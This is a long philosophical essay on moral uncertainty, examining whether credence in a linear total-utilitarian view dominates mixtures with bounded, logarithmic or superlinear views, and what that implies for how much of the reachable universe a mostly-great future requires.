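In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) still adds across theories, but adds the strengths of a person's desires instead of the theories' values. For each theory, the person asks how much they would want each option if they supposed the theory were true. They then weight the strength of each desire by their credence in the theory and add up the results. Because all the desires belong to one person, that person can compare them directly, without an exchange rate between theories.

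If she would still want the guarantee supposing the linear view is true, as many people might, she should take it. If she would want the gamble on that supposition, she should take it only if that preference is more than 99 times as strong as her preference for the guarantee supposing the bounded view is true. Makins argues that instrumental rationality, which concerns achieving one's own ends, does not require a person's desires to grow in proportion to a theory's stakes. Stakes can still influence her, but a high-stakes theory no longer determines the choices of everyone who gives it some credence.

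Makins argues that even if moral judgements motivate people by their nature, someone who supposed the linear view were true would not have to want the gamble enormously. That would follow only if moral judgements overrode all other motives. If they merely provide some motivation, its strength need not match the stakes. And anyone who thinks moral judgements override every other motive has little reason to complain when a high-stakes theory determines what she does.

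Makins's proposal is good advice for someone who cares about several things besides morality, but it is less useful to someone whose only aim is to bring about the better outcome. Her desires will follow the values of whichever theory she is supposing, so the linear view dominates again. The proposal also can't be used to work out how close a small utopia comes to the best feasible future, because the strength of someone's desires doesn't measure how good a future is.

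### Whether moral uncertainty is a special case

In a chapter on fanaticism, MacAskill and colleagues defend adding up value across theories. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which he should lie, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the lie has an expected value of minus infinity. Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested accepting this result as one possible reply. MacAskill and colleagues answer that nobody can act on it consistently. Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Once an option might be either infinitely good or infinitely bad, its expected value is undefined.

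They reply that ordinary uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty. For example, nobody should be completely certain that there isn't an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. They think that whatever solves the problem for uncertainty about facts will probably solve it for uncertainty about morality too, but they admit that decision theory has no wholly satisfactory solution yet.

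Baker doubts that such solutions will transfer to moral uncertainty. A bounded utility function lets someone who is unsure about facts stop worrying about enormous prizes. But someone unsure about morality can't simply choose to make every moral theory bounded, because she gives some credence to the linear view, which is unbounded.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which lets a cautious person give less weight to the chance of a better outcome than its probability, doesn't help either. In one of Buchak's examples, the person squares the probabilities. The gamble has a one in ten million chance of paying off by the linear view's standards (the 1% credence times the 0.001% chance of success). Squaring this gives 10^−14, and 10^−14 of 10^22 is still 100 million. The person could instead treat very small probabilities as zero, but Baker points out that she would then treat a near-certainty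 of winning a penny, with a tiny chance of doom, as a sure penny. The question of whether a small utopia is close to the best possible also involves no small chance of success that she could discount, only her 1% credence.

Baker also rejects the proposal to scale theories so that each has influence in proportion to its credence. If someone has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main teaching is to take it easy, equalised scales give the two equal influence. Yet it seems she should devote much more effort to helping the poor than to bowling. Baker concludes that adding up value is much less plausible than rival approaches that aren't fanatical.

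But most of the rivals do worse on this example. Because she has 51% credence in Dudeism, My Favourite Theory and the median both imply that she should go bowling, and they give the poor no weight. Another rival Baker mentions is a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain. Ninety-nine delegates for the bounded view and one for the linear view would probably choose the guarantee. Given more options, they might agree to secure a few star systems first and settle the rest afterwards, which would satisfy both sides quite well. This result is attractive, but it depends on which options are available and on bargaining rules that someone still has to choose.

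So the defence by MacAskill and colleagues shows that a bad result in cases of extreme stakes doesn't by itself justify one rule for facts and another for values, but it doesn't show that adding up value across theories is right in those cases.

They also have a reply that applies only to moral theories. Suppose utilitarianism and absolutism agree on how bad a lie is, instead of on how good it is to save a life. Then saving lives is infinitely more important on the utilitarian theory than absolutists suppose, and Doug should lie if he gives this scaling at least 1/99 as much credence as he gives absolutism.

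A similar move works for the bounded view. Suppose she gives some credence to a version of the bounded view scaled so that reaching its ceiling is as valuable as filling the whole universe is on the linear view. The guarantee is then worth about 6 × 10^21 on that version, and a credence of about one in six million in it is enough to outweigh the gamble's 10^15. But the linear view can be scaled up too. If she also gives a one-in-a-million credence to a version of the linear view with stakes a trillion times higher than usual, the gamble comes out ahead again.

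### Giving the linear view no credence, or almost none

The last way to avoid the takeover is to keep the sum but remove the linear view from it. MacAskill and colleagues consider and reject Ross's suggestion that a rational person might give fanatical theories zero or infinitesimal credence (smaller than every positive real number). On the standard understanding, someone with zero credence in a theory is certain that no evidence could change her mind. But she would have reason to reconsider if all her intellectual equals came to accept the theory after long reflection. An infinitesimal credence departs from standard probability theory, and MacAskill and colleagues think it is still far too low for views that serious philosophers have defended.

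Their examples are absolutist theories, but the point applies at least as strongly to the linear view. Greaves and Ord note that total utilitarianism's ranking of outcomes is a very natural extension of a plausible view about fixed-size populations, and that a sizeable minority of specialists accept it.

A related proposal lets an agent have some credence in the linear view but leave out of her calculations any theory she knows to be false. This works well against a mugger who claims magical powers, since most of us know he is lying. But Baker doesn't think we know that total utilitarianism is false. Being 99% confident that value has a ceiling isn't the same as knowing it, just as someone with one ticket in a hundred-ticket lottery doesn't know before the draw that she will lose.

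With λ = 1, a nonzero credence in the linear view below 1/N, or one in 10^22, would also keep a small utopia mostly great. That is about the probability of tossing 73 heads in a row. To get there from even odds, she would need 73 independent considerations, each twice as likely to hold if the linear view is false as if it is true. She would need about 34 if the saturation scale is a galaxy instead of a star system. Moral philosophers rarely find even a few independent considerations that strong.

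The linear view implies that the gamble is a better prospect than a guaranteed utopia, and if that seems clearly wrong, she should lower her credence in the view. But the bounded view has comparably strange implications, such as refusing the whole universe to avoid a minute risk, so this evidence can't favour the bounded view by a factor of 10^22. The fact that the linear view takes over the mixture is evidence about the rule for combining theories, not about whether a billionth galaxy is worth as much as the first.

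Arguing that utilities must be bounded wouldn't help her much against the linear view. Some decision theorists hold that a rational person's utilities must be bounded. If so, and if a moral theory's values were simply the utilities that it would be fitting for her to adopt, no unbounded theory could be true. Baker replies that it seems rationally permissible to value each extra happy day of life equally and to be neutral about risk, so she can't be certain that utilities must be bounded. Even if she were certain, she couldn't on that basis rule out a bounded view on which value grows in proportion to resources up to 10^30 star systems and then stops. Within a universe of 10^22 star systems, that view ranks every future exactly as the linear view does.

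Keeping her credence below 1/N would also make it depend on astronomy, much as range normalisation makes the exchange rate depend on it. Someone who believed in a one-galaxy universe and kept her credence just below the limit would have had to cut it by a factor of billions when she learned of the other galaxies. But the existence of more galaxies isn't evidence about how their value adds up. Her only reason for the cut would be to keep the linear view from deciding the answer.

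## Uncertainty about where value levels off and what the limit covers

Suppose someone gives the linear view no credence. She is certain that value has a ceiling but doesn't know how many star systems it would take to reach it. If she weights each bounded view by her credence in it and adds them up, the total can still grow almost in proportion to resources across the whole reachable universe.

### The credence that the limit is still ahead

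For simplicity, we assume that value rises one for one with resources up to a limit K and then stops. The saturation scale is now unknown, so we count resources in star systems, of which 10^22 are within reach. We again assume small-scale agreement, meaning that every version of the view gives the first star system the same value.

Suppose she has 50% credence that K is one star system, 30% that it is 1,000 and 20% that it is a million. The first system is worth 1 whatever K is. The second through thousandth systems add value only if K is above one, so each has an expected worth of 0.5. Each system from there to the millionth adds value only if K is a million, so its expected worth is 0.2. The total expected worth of the first million systems is 1 + 499.5 + 199,800, or about 200,300. A civilisation that makes good use of one star system therefore has about 0.0005% of the expected value it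 could achieve, although she thinks there is a 50% chance that it has already achieved all the value it can.

In general, if P(K > t) is her credence that the limit lies above t, the expected value of using R star systems is

V(R) = ∫ P(K > t) dt, taken from t = 0 to t = R.

The slope of V at R is P(K > R), so the value of one more star system equals her credence that civilisation has not yet reached the limit K. As R grows, V approaches the expected value of K, so V has a ceiling only if that expected value is finite.

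The linear view is the case in which K is infinite, and if a person gives that case credence p, the slope never falls below p. She arrives at the earlier mixture M, with λ = 1, if she gives credence p to there being no limit and spreads the rest so that her credence in a limit above R falls as e^(−R). The slower curve R/(1 + R) corresponds to a credence that falls as 1/(1 + R)². Any curve that starts with a slope of 1 and never gets steeper can arise in this way, so we can't tell from a person's ranking of futures whether she accepts one smoothly curving theory or divides her credence among many abrupt ones.

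### Limits with a heavy tail

Everything now depends on how quickly her credence falls as the proposed limit rises. A Pareto distribution, which economists use for large fortunes, makes it fall as a power: P(K > t) = t^(−a) for t above 1. With an exponent a of 1, a limit above ten million systems is a tenth as likely as a limit above one million. Integrating gives

V(R) = 1 + (R^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a),

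or 1 + ln R when a is exactly 1.

| Exponent a | Growth of the sum | Value of all 10^22 systems | Share achieved with ten systems | Systems needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Levels off at 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1.1 | Levels off at 11 | 10.9 | 0.28 | about 370 |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 51.7 | 0.064 | about 6 × 10^10 |
| 0.9 | As R^0.1 | about 1,580 | 0.002 | about 10^19 |
| 0.5 | As the square root of R | 2 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^−11 | 2.5 × 10^21 |

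In the last three rows the sum has no ceiling, although every theory in it has one. Lowering the exponent from 1.1 to 0.9 raises her credence that the limit lies above a million star systems from about one in four million to about one in 250,000. Nobody has opinions about ethics precise enough to tell these credences apart, yet the change raises the amount of resources needed for a mostly-great future from a few hundred star systems to about 10^19.

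Intuitions about gambles don't settle the matter either. With an exponent of 0.9, a guarantee of one flourishing star system is worth 1 and a 0.001% chance of filling the universe is worth about 0.016, so someone with this view takes the guarantee, as most people would. But the guaranteed future has only about 0.06% of the achievable value, so she still has to say that common-sense utopia falls far short of the best achievable future.

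### Limits spread evenly over powers of ten

Someone with no idea of the right scale might spread her credence evenly over the powers of ten from 1 to 10^22. She thinks a limit between one and ten star systems is as likely as a limit between 10^21 and 10^22. Then

P(K > t) = 1 − log₁₀(t)/22.

At 10^11 star systems, about half the number in the Milky Way, a further system is still worth half as much as the first. If a civilisation uses a fraction x of everything within reach, its share of the achievable value is very close to x(1 − ln x), which equals one half when x is about 0.19. A mostly-great future therefore takes about 19% of all reachable resources, used in the best way, compared with 50% on the linear view. A civilisation that fills the Milky Way and stops has a share of about 5 × 10^−10, which is about 26 times its share on the linear view but still almost nothing.

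She gives limits between 10^21 and 10^22 a credence of 1/22, or about 4.5%, but those limits account for 90% of the value of using everything. They have the same effect as a small credence in the linear view.

The top of her range matters far more than the bottom, and having no idea where value levels off doesn't help her choose the top. If the range ends at 10^12 instead of 10^22, reaching half the achievable value takes 19% of 10^12 systems, roughly one Milky Way. If it extends to 10^44, the slope stays above one half throughout the reachable universe, and reaching half the value takes 49% of all resources.

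A critic could reply that there is little reason to accept a high limit. People usually adopt a ceiling because they think something like common-sense utopia is already close to the best, which suggests a limit of a few star systems. A footnote in Forethought's edition of the essays makes a similar point, that views with a very high ceiling seem poorly motivated because they don't respect that intuition. This is a good reason for low credence in high limits, but the credence has to be extremely low. For the guarantee to beat the 0.001% gamble on her sum, her average limit must be below 100,000 star systems, with any limit above 10^22 counted as 10^22. Her credence that the limit lies beyond everything within reach can therefore be at most one in 10^17.

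### Matching ceilings instead of slopes

These results assume that all the versions give the first star system the same value. If she instead gives every version the same ceiling, a version with limit K assigns R/K up to its limit and 1 after that. No version assigns more than 1, so the sum can't exceed 1 either, whatever her credences over finite limits. The linear view has no ceiling, so she can include it only by scaling it to the reachable resources, as range normalisation does.

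If credence about where value levels off is spread evenly over powers of ten, reaching half the achievable value takes about 37 billion star systems, less than a fifth of the Milky Way. With matching slopes, it took almost 2 × 10^21, about fifty billion times as many. Ten star systems have 6.5% of the achievable value, so a small utopia still isn't mostly great, but a modest expansion would make it so.

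The right scaling depends on what she is unsure about. Suppose she has been assuming a limit of one star system and comes to believe that the limit is a thousand. If she matches ceilings, she must conclude that founding a new town matters a thousandth as much as she thought. That is strange if she was only unsure when value stops growing. It makes more sense if she thinks of goodness as closeness to an ideal, because each step then covers a smaller fraction of the distance to a more distant ideal. The usual motive for a ceiling is doubt about the value of later additions, so matching slopes seems more natural when she is unsure about K.

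### A limit for each galaxy

So far the limit has applied to everything a civilisation starting from Earth adds to the world. It could instead apply to each galaxy separately, with total value being the sum across galaxies. The best achievable value is then proportional to the number of galaxies, so the view would look linear to someone who considered only large expansions.

If the saturation scale within a galaxy is one star system, a civilisation that uses ten star systems in each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies gets 99.995% of the achievable value. It uses 200 billion star systems in total, about the number in the Milky Way. A civilisation that fills the Milky Way and goes nowhere else uses about as many star systems but gets only one 20-billionth of the achievable value.

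If each galaxy has its own limit on value, a mostly-great future requires a civilisation to spread widely and do very little else. An average reachable galaxy has about 500 billion star systems. A civilisation that fills it but gets only a billionth of the best possible value from each system still has the equivalent of 500 well-used systems, far more than it needs. This weakens the step from linearity to a narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that linear views are separable "at some level of granularity", and a view with a limit per galaxy is separable at the level of galaxies. But their case for a narrow target also requires that civilisations waste most of the possible value by using resources poorly, and poor use hardly matters with a limit per galaxy. If surviving civilisations usually spread through most of the reachable universe, mostly-great futures are common on this view.

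A limit per galaxy is a weak way to avoid the narrow target, for two reasons. First, it revives the problem with gambles. A guaranteed utopia in one star system is worth at most 1, while a 0.001% chance of a flourishing society in every reachable galaxy has an expected value of 200,000. Second, a small credence in the ordinary linear view outweighs it. With 1% credence in that view and λ = 1, using all resources well is worth 10^20 through the linear part and about 2 × 10^10 through the part with a limit per galaxy, so careless use of resources again loses nearly all the value.

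A separate limit for each galaxy also seems hard to justify. If two galaxies merged, the most value their inhabitants could achieve together would halve, even if the merger affected none of them. Someone who caps value because repeated kinds of lives add little has no reason to count separately in each galaxy, since a life in one can repeat a life in another.

### A limit on the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the limit most naturally applies to the value of the entire universe, including the parts we can't reach. They argue that such a view is linear in practice. The universe probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations, so humanity can change the total value only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch.

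Tarsney and Thomas collect figures for the size of the universe and of the part we could reach. The observable universe has about 400 billion galaxies, of which we could reach 20 billion. Astronomers have found no positive curvature in the observable universe, which implies that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part. The whole is therefore at least 154 times the size of the part we could reach, with no known upper limit.

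Suppose the unreachable part of the universe is 153 times as large as the part we can reach, and its inhabitants use all of it well. If universal value follows the curve R/(1 + R), where R is resources measured in star systems, the last system humanity could add is worth 98.7% as much as the first. We would need 49.8% of our resources to achieve half of what we could, so in practice this view is almost the same as the linear one.

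But the argument works only if the slope hardly changes along humanity's short stretch of the curve, a condition that Moorhouse and MacAskill don't spell out. On the exponential curve, that depends on the saturation scale alone, which would have to be far more than 10^22 star systems. Being a small part of a large universe isn't enough, because existing resources shrink all further gains by the same factor. With a saturation scale of one star system, humanity's first ten systems would achieve 99.995% of what it could add, however many aliens there are.

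#### What Tarsney and Thomas prove

Their theorems concern theories that care about averages. Suppose Z people exist whatever we do, with average well-being c, and we add F people with average well-being f. The average rises by

F(f − c)/(F + Z).

As F grows, this has the same shape as R/(1 + R), with Z as the saturation scale. The average view is therefore bounded, and levels off once the people we add outnumber those who exist anyway. While F is much smaller than Z, the gain is almost proportional to F.

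Even a relatively small Z can change a ranking. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, ten billion people have well-being 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create a huge number of new people with well-being 1.5. If nobody else exists, the average view favours the first option no matter how many people the second creates. But if the second option creates a trillion people, Tarsney and Thomas's general formula for the threshold implies that the average view favours it once about 3.4 billion other beings exist with average well-being zero. They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs.

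The theorems cover ratios of value differences as well as rankings, so the average view also comes to rank gambles the same way as its linear counterpart. The same is true of variable-value theories. Their near-linearity comes from the average, so it remains even if their function of population size is exponential.

But a background population that merely looks large may not be enough. Tarsney and Thomas ask how much the present generation should sacrifice to avert a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future people from existing. In their example, ten billion people are alive now with well-being 1, the future people would have well-being 2, and the background average is zero. The catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening. The largest sacrifice worth making for a one-in-a-billion cut in that chance is as follows.

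| Background population | Sacrifice on the average view, as a share of present well-being |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% |
| 10^13 | 0.0004% |
| 10^20 | 2% |

The linear counterpart also gives 2%. The background of 10^13 comes from weighting each past mammal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, with some rounding down. This background makes the sacrifice two thousand times larger than it would be with no background, but a larger future population would hardly increase the sacrifice further, because the future people already far outnumber the background.

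Even the most generous count of past animals is small compared with the population of a civilisation that settles the stars. Tarsney and Thomas put past vertebrates at 5 × 10^20 or more, and they cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support 10^52 lives. If the background population consisted only of past animals, value on the average view would be 95% of the way to its ceiling with 10^22 future people. Near-linearity at cosmic scale therefore depends on there being many civilisations beyond our reach, and Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about that than about their claim on animals.

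If those civilisations exist, their well-being matters too. New lives improve the average only if their well-being is above c. Suppose the best lives we could create have well-being 100 and the aliens average 90. A human civilisation of the largest possible size then needs an average of 95 to be mostly great, and it makes the universe worse if its average is below 90. On the total view, an average of 50 would be enough. Such a bounded view can therefore make the target narrower than the linear view does.

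#### The size of the slope

Someone who is certain of a universe-wide limit can ignore the steepness of the curve at our position, because only ratios affect her choices, but the steepness matters once she mixes that view with others. We can't learn the steepness from Tarsney and Thomas's results, which concern only rankings and ratios.

The survival formula gives a way to estimate the worth of one more star system. If the rest of the universe already uses about 1.5 × 10^24 star systems well, that worth equals her credence that the universal limit is above that number.

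| Credence about the universal limit | Worth of one more star system | Worth of all 10^22 within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/(1 + t)², which gives the curve R/(1 + R) | 4 × 10^−49 | 4 × 10^−27 |
| Pareto with exponent 1 | 7 × 10^−25 | 0.007 |
| Even over powers of ten up to 10^30 | 0.19 | 2 × 10^21 |

The view in each row is almost perfectly linear across our part of the universe. Suppose she splits her credence equally between one of these views and another on which humanity's own contribution levels off at 1 after a few star systems. A small utopia still has more than 99% of the achievable value if she uses either of the first two rows, but practically none if she uses the third.

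The table's unit of value is the worth of the first star system in an otherwise empty universe. If she instead uses what a new town is worth today, with the aliens already there, every row has a slope of 1 and the universe-wide limit has as much weight as the linear view. That may seem more sensible, since nobody judges how much a town matters by imagining an empty universe. But it makes the ceiling enormously more valuable than she would otherwise have supposed.

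#### Counting only what we can affect

A defender of ceilings could leave the aliens out by applying the theory only to the region we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this restriction gives up the idea of making the world better as a whole. They also show that it can bring people with identical values into conflict.

In their example, A and B both want the highest average well-being among people in their own future. A must create either one life at 0, which ends before B acts, or one life at −1, which starts after B acts. B then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If A creates the life at 0, it lies in B's past, so B chooses the one person at 6 for an average of 6. If A creates the life at −1, B has to count it and chooses the three people, because an average of 3.5 is better than 2.5. A foresees this and creates the life at −1, since A's future then averages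 3.5 instead of 3. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three people at 5, which averages 3.75 for A and 5 for B.

### A limit on the difference humanity makes

The remaining option is to cap the difference humanity makes compared with what would have happened without us. The bounded view used throughout the earlier sections, with a saturation scale of one star system, has this kind of cap. Aliens don't affect it, and it can count common-sense utopia as close to the best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the cap must be low enough for a civilisation to approach it with the resources it can reach, since otherwise this view is nearly linear too.

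Their main objection is that such views violate stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it offers at least as high a chance of a world at least that good, and a higher chance for some level. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the violation with a fair coin. The numbers measure how good the whole world is, and x is a small positive amount.

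| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A gives 10 or 20 on a fair coin flip. Option B gives 10 or slightly more than 20 on a fair coin flip. Which side of the coin gives which outcome doesn't affect how good an option is, so B is better.

Now look at the difference the agent makes. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 on either side, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. Anyone who is averse to risk in the difference she makes will prefer A when x is small enough. If she values a difference at its square root, A scores about 3.16 and B scores half the square root of 20 + x, so she prefers A for every x below 20. (The working paper gives 2.5, which seems to be a slip.)

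A cap makes this worse. If differences above 10 count as 10, A is worth 10 and B is worth 5 on average, however large x is. She would therefore choose A, turning down an even chance of a world a billion times better to be sure that she caused some of the good.

The coin could represent our ignorance about the rest of the universe. On heads, a distant civilisation has already created a world of value 10, and on tails it has died out. A project that succeeds only if that civilisation has died out can be better for the universe than a safe one, but a cap on humanity's contribution doesn't take this into account.

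Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences cannot be purely benevolent. They leave open whether a person may have them for other reasons, such as wanting her life to have meaning. The objection is more serious for a theory of which outcomes are better. A defender could avoid it by denying that alien lives have any value, so that only what humanity adds counts, but the theory would then no longer describe impartial goodness, as it was supposed to.

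Greaves and colleagues also show what happens when several agents reason this way. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives, or a risky one, which saves either none or four. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. If each man caps his own contribution at two lives, the risky project is worth 1 to him and the safe one 2 − x, so he chooses the safe project whenever x is below 1. Together they then achieve 4 − 2x, when they would have achieved 4 for certain if both had taken the risk. The same loss could happen on a vast scale in a universe where many civilisations each cap their own contribution.

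*Better difference-making views* offers several repairs. One is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before taking differences, so it no longer matters which outcome occurs in which state of the world. In the coin example, this means comparing the worst outcome of each option with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and the best with the best. Option A adds 10 and 10, and B adds 10 and 10 + x. B is better for every positive x if there is no cap, but the two options tie if the cap is 10.

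So a hard cap still doesn't rank B above A. The repair works for a smooth limit, because a curve that approaches its ceiling without reaching it would rank B higher. But the repair doesn't help Rio and Renzo. If each assumes the other does nothing, the baseline is zero lives in every state, so there is nothing to sort, and both still choose the safe project.

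## Mixtures with logarithmic, superlinear or several linear views

The linear view has dominated the mixtures so far because it keeps growing after bounded views level off. Other views might grow faster still, and they would dominate the linear view for the same reason. We still count resources in star systems, of which 10^22 are within reach.

### The growth-rate rule

Suppose a person adds up the values that several views assign, weighting them by fixed credences and exchange rates. If the ratio of one view's value to each other view's value grows without limit as resources grow, that view's share of the sum approaches 100%. This holds for any credence above zero, because the credence only multiplies the view's value by a constant. With enough resources, a logarithmic view (on which each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of value) therefore outweighs a bounded one,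 a linear view outweighs both, and a superlinear view (on which doubling the resources more than doubles the value) outweighs all three.

A view on which all outcomes are equally good is at the slow end. Greaves and Ord point out that such a "uniform" theory doesn't affect how a person ranks her options. If she has 99.9% credence in it and divides the rest equally between two other theories, she ranks options as if she had 50% credence in each of those two.

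There may be no fastest-growing view. Suppose she gives credence 1/2 to R, 1/4 to R², 1/8 to R³ and so on. With two star systems, each view contributes 1, so the sum over infinitely many views is infinite. Her credences must shrink much faster than this for the rule to give an answer.

### What finite reach changes

Suppose she has 10% credence in the linear view and one-in-a-billion credence in a view on which value grows as R², and both views give one star system a value of 1. At 10^8 star systems, each view contributes ten million to expected value. At 10^22 systems, the quadratic view contributes 10^14 times as much as the linear one. If value on the faster view grows only as R^1.1, that view doesn't overtake the linear one until 10^80 systems, and at 10^22 it still contributes less than two millionths of the total.

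In general, a view that grows as R^a, with credence q, overtakes a linear view with credence p at R = (p/q)^(1/(a−1)).

| Faster view | Where it overtakes, at one-in-a-billion credence | Credence it needs to overtake within reach |
|---|---|---|
| R^1.1 | 10^80 systems | 0.06% |
| R^1.5 | 10^16 systems | 10^−12 |
| R² | 10^8 systems | 10^−23 |
| R³ | 10^4 systems | 10^−45 |
| 2^R − 1 | about 32 systems | one in a number with 3 × 10^21 digits |

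These figures depend on the size at which the linear and R² views agree. We could match the bounded and linear views by their slopes near zero, but that doesn't work here because R² is negligible next to R when R is small. She has to choose a size at which the two are equal. If they agree on the value of one person, R² overtakes at a hundred million people and already settles choices about the Earth's present population. If they agree on the value of an average reachable galaxy, with 500 billion star systems, R² overtakes at 5 × 10^19 systems. If they agree on the value of the whole reachable universe, as range normalisation requires, R² never overtakes within that universe.

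An unbounded view can matter little if it grows slowly. On the logarithmic view ln(1 + R), all 10^22 systems are worth only 50.7. With 1% credence in this view and 99% in the exponential bounded view, the logarithmic part contributes at most 0.51 and the bounded part 0.99. The logarithmic part would exceed the bounded part only beyond about 10^43 systems. A civilisation of ten star systems has 68% of the achievable value, so its future is mostly great even though the mixture is unbounded.

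The linear view can be in the same position. Suppose nearly all her credence is in the logarithmic view and 10^−21 is in the linear one. If a civilisation uses everything within reach, the logarithmic part is worth 50.7 and the linear part 10, so the logarithmic view contributes more throughout the reachable range. The linear part still raises the number of star systems needed for half the achievable value, from 10^11 on the logarithmic view alone (about half the Milky Way) to 1.5 × 10^13 on the mixture (about 75 Milky Ways).

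Moorhouse and MacAskill set unbounded sublinear views aside because these seem to violate separability, as bounded views do, and to favour fanatical gambles, as linear views do. But the logarithmic view hardly favours fanatical gambles in our universe. On that view, a guarantee of one flourishing star system is worth 0.69, while a 0.001% chance of filling the reachable universe is worth 0.0005. The gamble would be better only if the prize were more than about 10^30,000 star systems.

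They also think these views are fussier than bounded ones. That is right for small utopias, since on the logarithmic view a utopia of ten star systems has less than 5% of the achievable value. But on the same view, a civilisation that fills the reachable universe and uses it only 1% as well as it could has 91% of that value.

### Superlinear value as an objection

If 1% credence in the linear view overrides a bounded view, one-in-a-billion credence in the R² view should override the linear view. A critic can say that anyone who finds the second result absurd has reason to doubt the first. Adding up value across views does not specially protect total utilitarianism. Greaves and Ord themselves refer to cases, described by Larry Temkin, in which much more is at stake according to other views, and those views override it.

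Moorhouse and MacAskill call superlinear views very implausible and give two reasons in a footnote. The first is that superlinear views are not separable. If value equals R², the first star system adds 1, the second adds 3 and the last one within reach adds about 2 × 10^22, so the value of settling a planet depends enormously on what exists elsewhere. The second is that these views are "ultra-fanatical", because they imply that a high risk of extinction is worth accepting for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

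The charge of ultra-fanaticism is fair only if value grows extremely fast. Suppose a delay would reduce the number of star systems civilisation can use by one billionth. On the linear view, avoiding the delay is worth an extinction risk of up to one in a billion. On R² it is worth up to two in a billion, and on R³ up to three in a billion. But with exponential growth such as 2^R, one extra star system doubles the value of the future and is worth almost a 50% risk of extinction. R² is far more extreme than the linear view when a civilisation can gamble what it has for a chance of much more. On the linear view, a civilisation that fills an average galaxy should give it up for anything better than a one-in-20-billion chance of filling all 20 billion galaxies. On R² it should do so for anything better than a one in 4 × 10^20 chance.

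Superlinear views stay in the sum even if they are very implausible. With 10% credence in the linear view, the R² view stops mattering only if our credence in it is well below 10^−23. Opponents of the linear view needed a similarly tiny credence in that view to keep it from taking over, and such a low credence was hard to justify for a view with serious defenders. If superlinear views have fewer serious defenders, we can justify a lower credence in them than in the linear view, but not one lower by twenty powers of ten.

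A defender of the linear takeover has a better reply if she replaces the plain sum with a kind of trimmed mean, which could discard theories whose combined credence is below a limit of one in a million. The linear view, with a credence of 1%, would stay in, and R², with a credence of one in a billion, would drop out. This fits the distinction Greaves and Ord draw between insurance and Pascal's Mugging. But it works only if her combined credence in all superlinear views is below the limit, and she has to defend the limit.

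Alternatively, she could accept that R² takes over. The objection would then count against the claim that the mixture behaves like the linear view, but mostly-great futures would be even harder to reach. On R², half the achievable value takes 71% of all reachable resources, used in the best way, compared with 50% on the linear view. A civilisation that settles 90% of what it can reach would need to get 79% of the best possible value from its resources, instead of 56%.

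### Where increasing returns might come from

There are some reasons to expect value to grow faster than resources, at least for a while. One is the gain from specialisation and trade. This reason is empirical, so total utilitarians can accept it without changing their theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that more complex and interconnected minds might have far better experiences than any human has, which could favour one large mind over many small ones.

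Neither reason obviously supports superlinear growth at cosmic scale. Suppose the value of a mind grows with the square of its size up to a thousand star systems, beyond which signals between its parts are too slow for it to function as one mind. A mind of that size is worth a million. The best future contains as many minds of this size as possible and has a value of 1,000R. Growth is therefore linear at large scales, with an exchange rate of 1,000 instead of 1. A civilisation of any size that builds only minds the size of one star system achieves only a thousandth of the possible value.

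Relationships between people suggest a moral argument for superlinear value. A million people form about half a trillion pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the population. If every pair could add value, total value might grow in the same way. This argument may work for a village, but it is hard to extend to a supercluster. People have limited time and attention, so the number of relationships each person can maintain doesn't keep rising with the population, and people in galaxies that are permanently out of contact can't have relationships at all.

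A superlinear view also has to specify what it covers. Suppose it covers the whole universe, and the inhabitants of the part we can't reach already make good use of 153 times as many star systems as the 10^22 we can reach. Under R², the first system we add is worth about 3 × 10^24, and the last is worth less than 1% more. The view is therefore linear in practice, for the same reason that some universe-wide bounded views are. It could dominate the mixture, and the mixture would still rank our futures as the linear view does.

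If the view instead applies only to the difference humanity makes, it violates stochastic dominance, as capped differences do. In the coin example from Greaves and colleagues, the world is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails if we do nothing. One project raises these values to 20 and 10. Another leaves heads at 10 and raises tails to 18. The first project adds 10 either way, and 10 squared is 100. The second adds 0 or 18, and the squares of these, 0 and 324, average 162. A person who squares differences therefore chooses an even chance of 10 or 18 over an even chance of 10 or 20.

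### Theories that inflate all stakes

The universe-wide version of R² makes each of our star systems about 3 × 10^24 times as valuable as the ordinary linear view does. "Hysterical" theories inflate value in a simpler way, and Greaves and Ord respond by giving them very low credence, though not necessarily zero. They cite a 2006 article by Jacob Ross in support.

That answer works better against hysterical theories than against superlinear ones. A millionfold inflation gives a theory a million times its usual weight at every scale, so a credence far below one in a million makes it harmless. By contrast, the credence that would make R² harmless falls as the reachable universe grows, so no fixed credence is low enough for every universe. But inflation has no upper limit either. If her credence in a version inflated by 10^n is 10^−n, every version contributes equally and the sum is infinite,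 so her credence has to fall faster than the stakes rise.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that two theories can differ only in their stakes. In one of their examples, Thomas at first thinks that human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare, because he believes that animals are merely sentient, whereas humans are also rational, and that rationality gives welfare extra value. Later he decides that the two kinds of welfare are equally valuable. He might have concluded that rationality adds nothing, so human welfare matters less than he thought, or that animals are rational too, so animal welfare matters more. The two resulting theories weigh humans against animals in the same way, but everything matters ten times as much on the second.

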